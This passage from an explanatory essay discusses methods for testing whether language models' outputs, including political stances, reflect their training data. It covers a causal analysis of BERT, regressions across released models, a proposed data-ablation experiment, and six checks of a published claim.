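The notation do(X) means setting X, as an experimenter would, instead of observing it. Here X is whether a word is the subject's most frequent partner, and Z is roughly how often the two occur together. Being the most frequent partner made BERT about 18.5 percentage points more likely to predict a word. Across 25 versions of BERT with different random seeds, the average effect was 17.8 points, and in untrained models it was close to zero. The effect varied widely with the type of fact, from almost nothing for people's occupations to 58 points for the manufacturers of products.

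This approach needs no retraining, but it needs the full training data and a correct causal graph. It also assumes that the researchers have measured everything that affects both the cause and the outcome, which Elazar and colleagues describe as a strong and untestable assumption. The assumption would be harder to defend for political opinions than for facts, because source, genre, writing quality and post-training could all matter.

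Researchers can run regressions across models that developers have already released, using the existing differences between them instead of making deliberate changes. Liu and colleagues predicted the scores of 92 base models on a range of tests, at first from model size and the number of training tokens alone. Adding details of the models' design and data reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the test. Models whose data was more than about 20% to 25% code did better at programming but worse on several language tests.

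Such a regression takes little compute, but models with more code in their data may differ in other ways, and developers are more likely to release models that turned out well. Liu and colleagues call their analysis observational for these reasons, and they trained a few small models to check it. The results largely agreed with the regression. It seems sensible to use a regression to generate hypotheses and a few training runs to test them.

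For the political case, a useful experiment would change the training data on one issue at a time. Researchers could remove half of the documents that support restrictive migration, replace them with non-political text, and train a small model several times on each version of the data. If the model's answers on migration changed but its answers on welfare did not, the migration documents would be the likely cause, and the size of the change would show how much the answers shift for a given change in the data. If all its answers shifted together, the model would have learned a general political leaning.

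### Six checks

In their discussion, Ceron and colleagues conclude that "model behavior closely reflects the distribution of political content in the underlying data". Readers could easily take this to mean that the proportions match, so it is a good claim to test with one check for each of the six assumptions.

1. Did the researchers count the text that the model trained on? For Olmo 3 they did, because they sampled the published mixtures and not the raw crawl. They counted documents, though, and training gives more weight to long ones. Falcon2 also trained on Reddit posts, books and scientific papers, which a count of RefinedWeb leaves out.

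2. Does the count cover text that resembles the prompt? The prompts ask for agreement or disagreement with a short statement about European politics, while the count includes every kind of English document. A fairer count would give more weight to text such as voting guides and answers to political questions. In the study of image captions, matching of this kind removed about two-thirds of the apparent gap between data and outputs.

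3. Do the outputs change in step with the corpus share? A correlation can't answer this. One needs the slope and the offset, along with the number of documents behind each share, since a model may barely register a view that it has seen only a few times. The stance of RefinedWeb on migration, for example, rests on 514 documents in the sample.

4. Could text outside the count explain the answers? On the present evidence it could. A model with the same left-wing lean on everything would match RefinedWeb at 0.91, and such a lean could come from documents on any political subject. Wording all the policies in the same direction would be a cheap first test, and changing the data on one issue a much better one.

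5. Did the researchers sample at the learned probabilities? They did, using a temperature of 1 and many versions of each statement, so the decoding rule is unlikely to have exaggerated the majority view. But the scores leave out the statements that a model didn't answer. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, what remains may not be typical of the model.

6. Do the proportions survive post-training? For Olmo 3, the direction survives on all eight policies, but the strength of the opinions changes. The claim therefore holds for which side the model takes. To predict how often the finished assistant takes it, one would also have to count the demonstrations and preference pairs, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 in the pretraining data.
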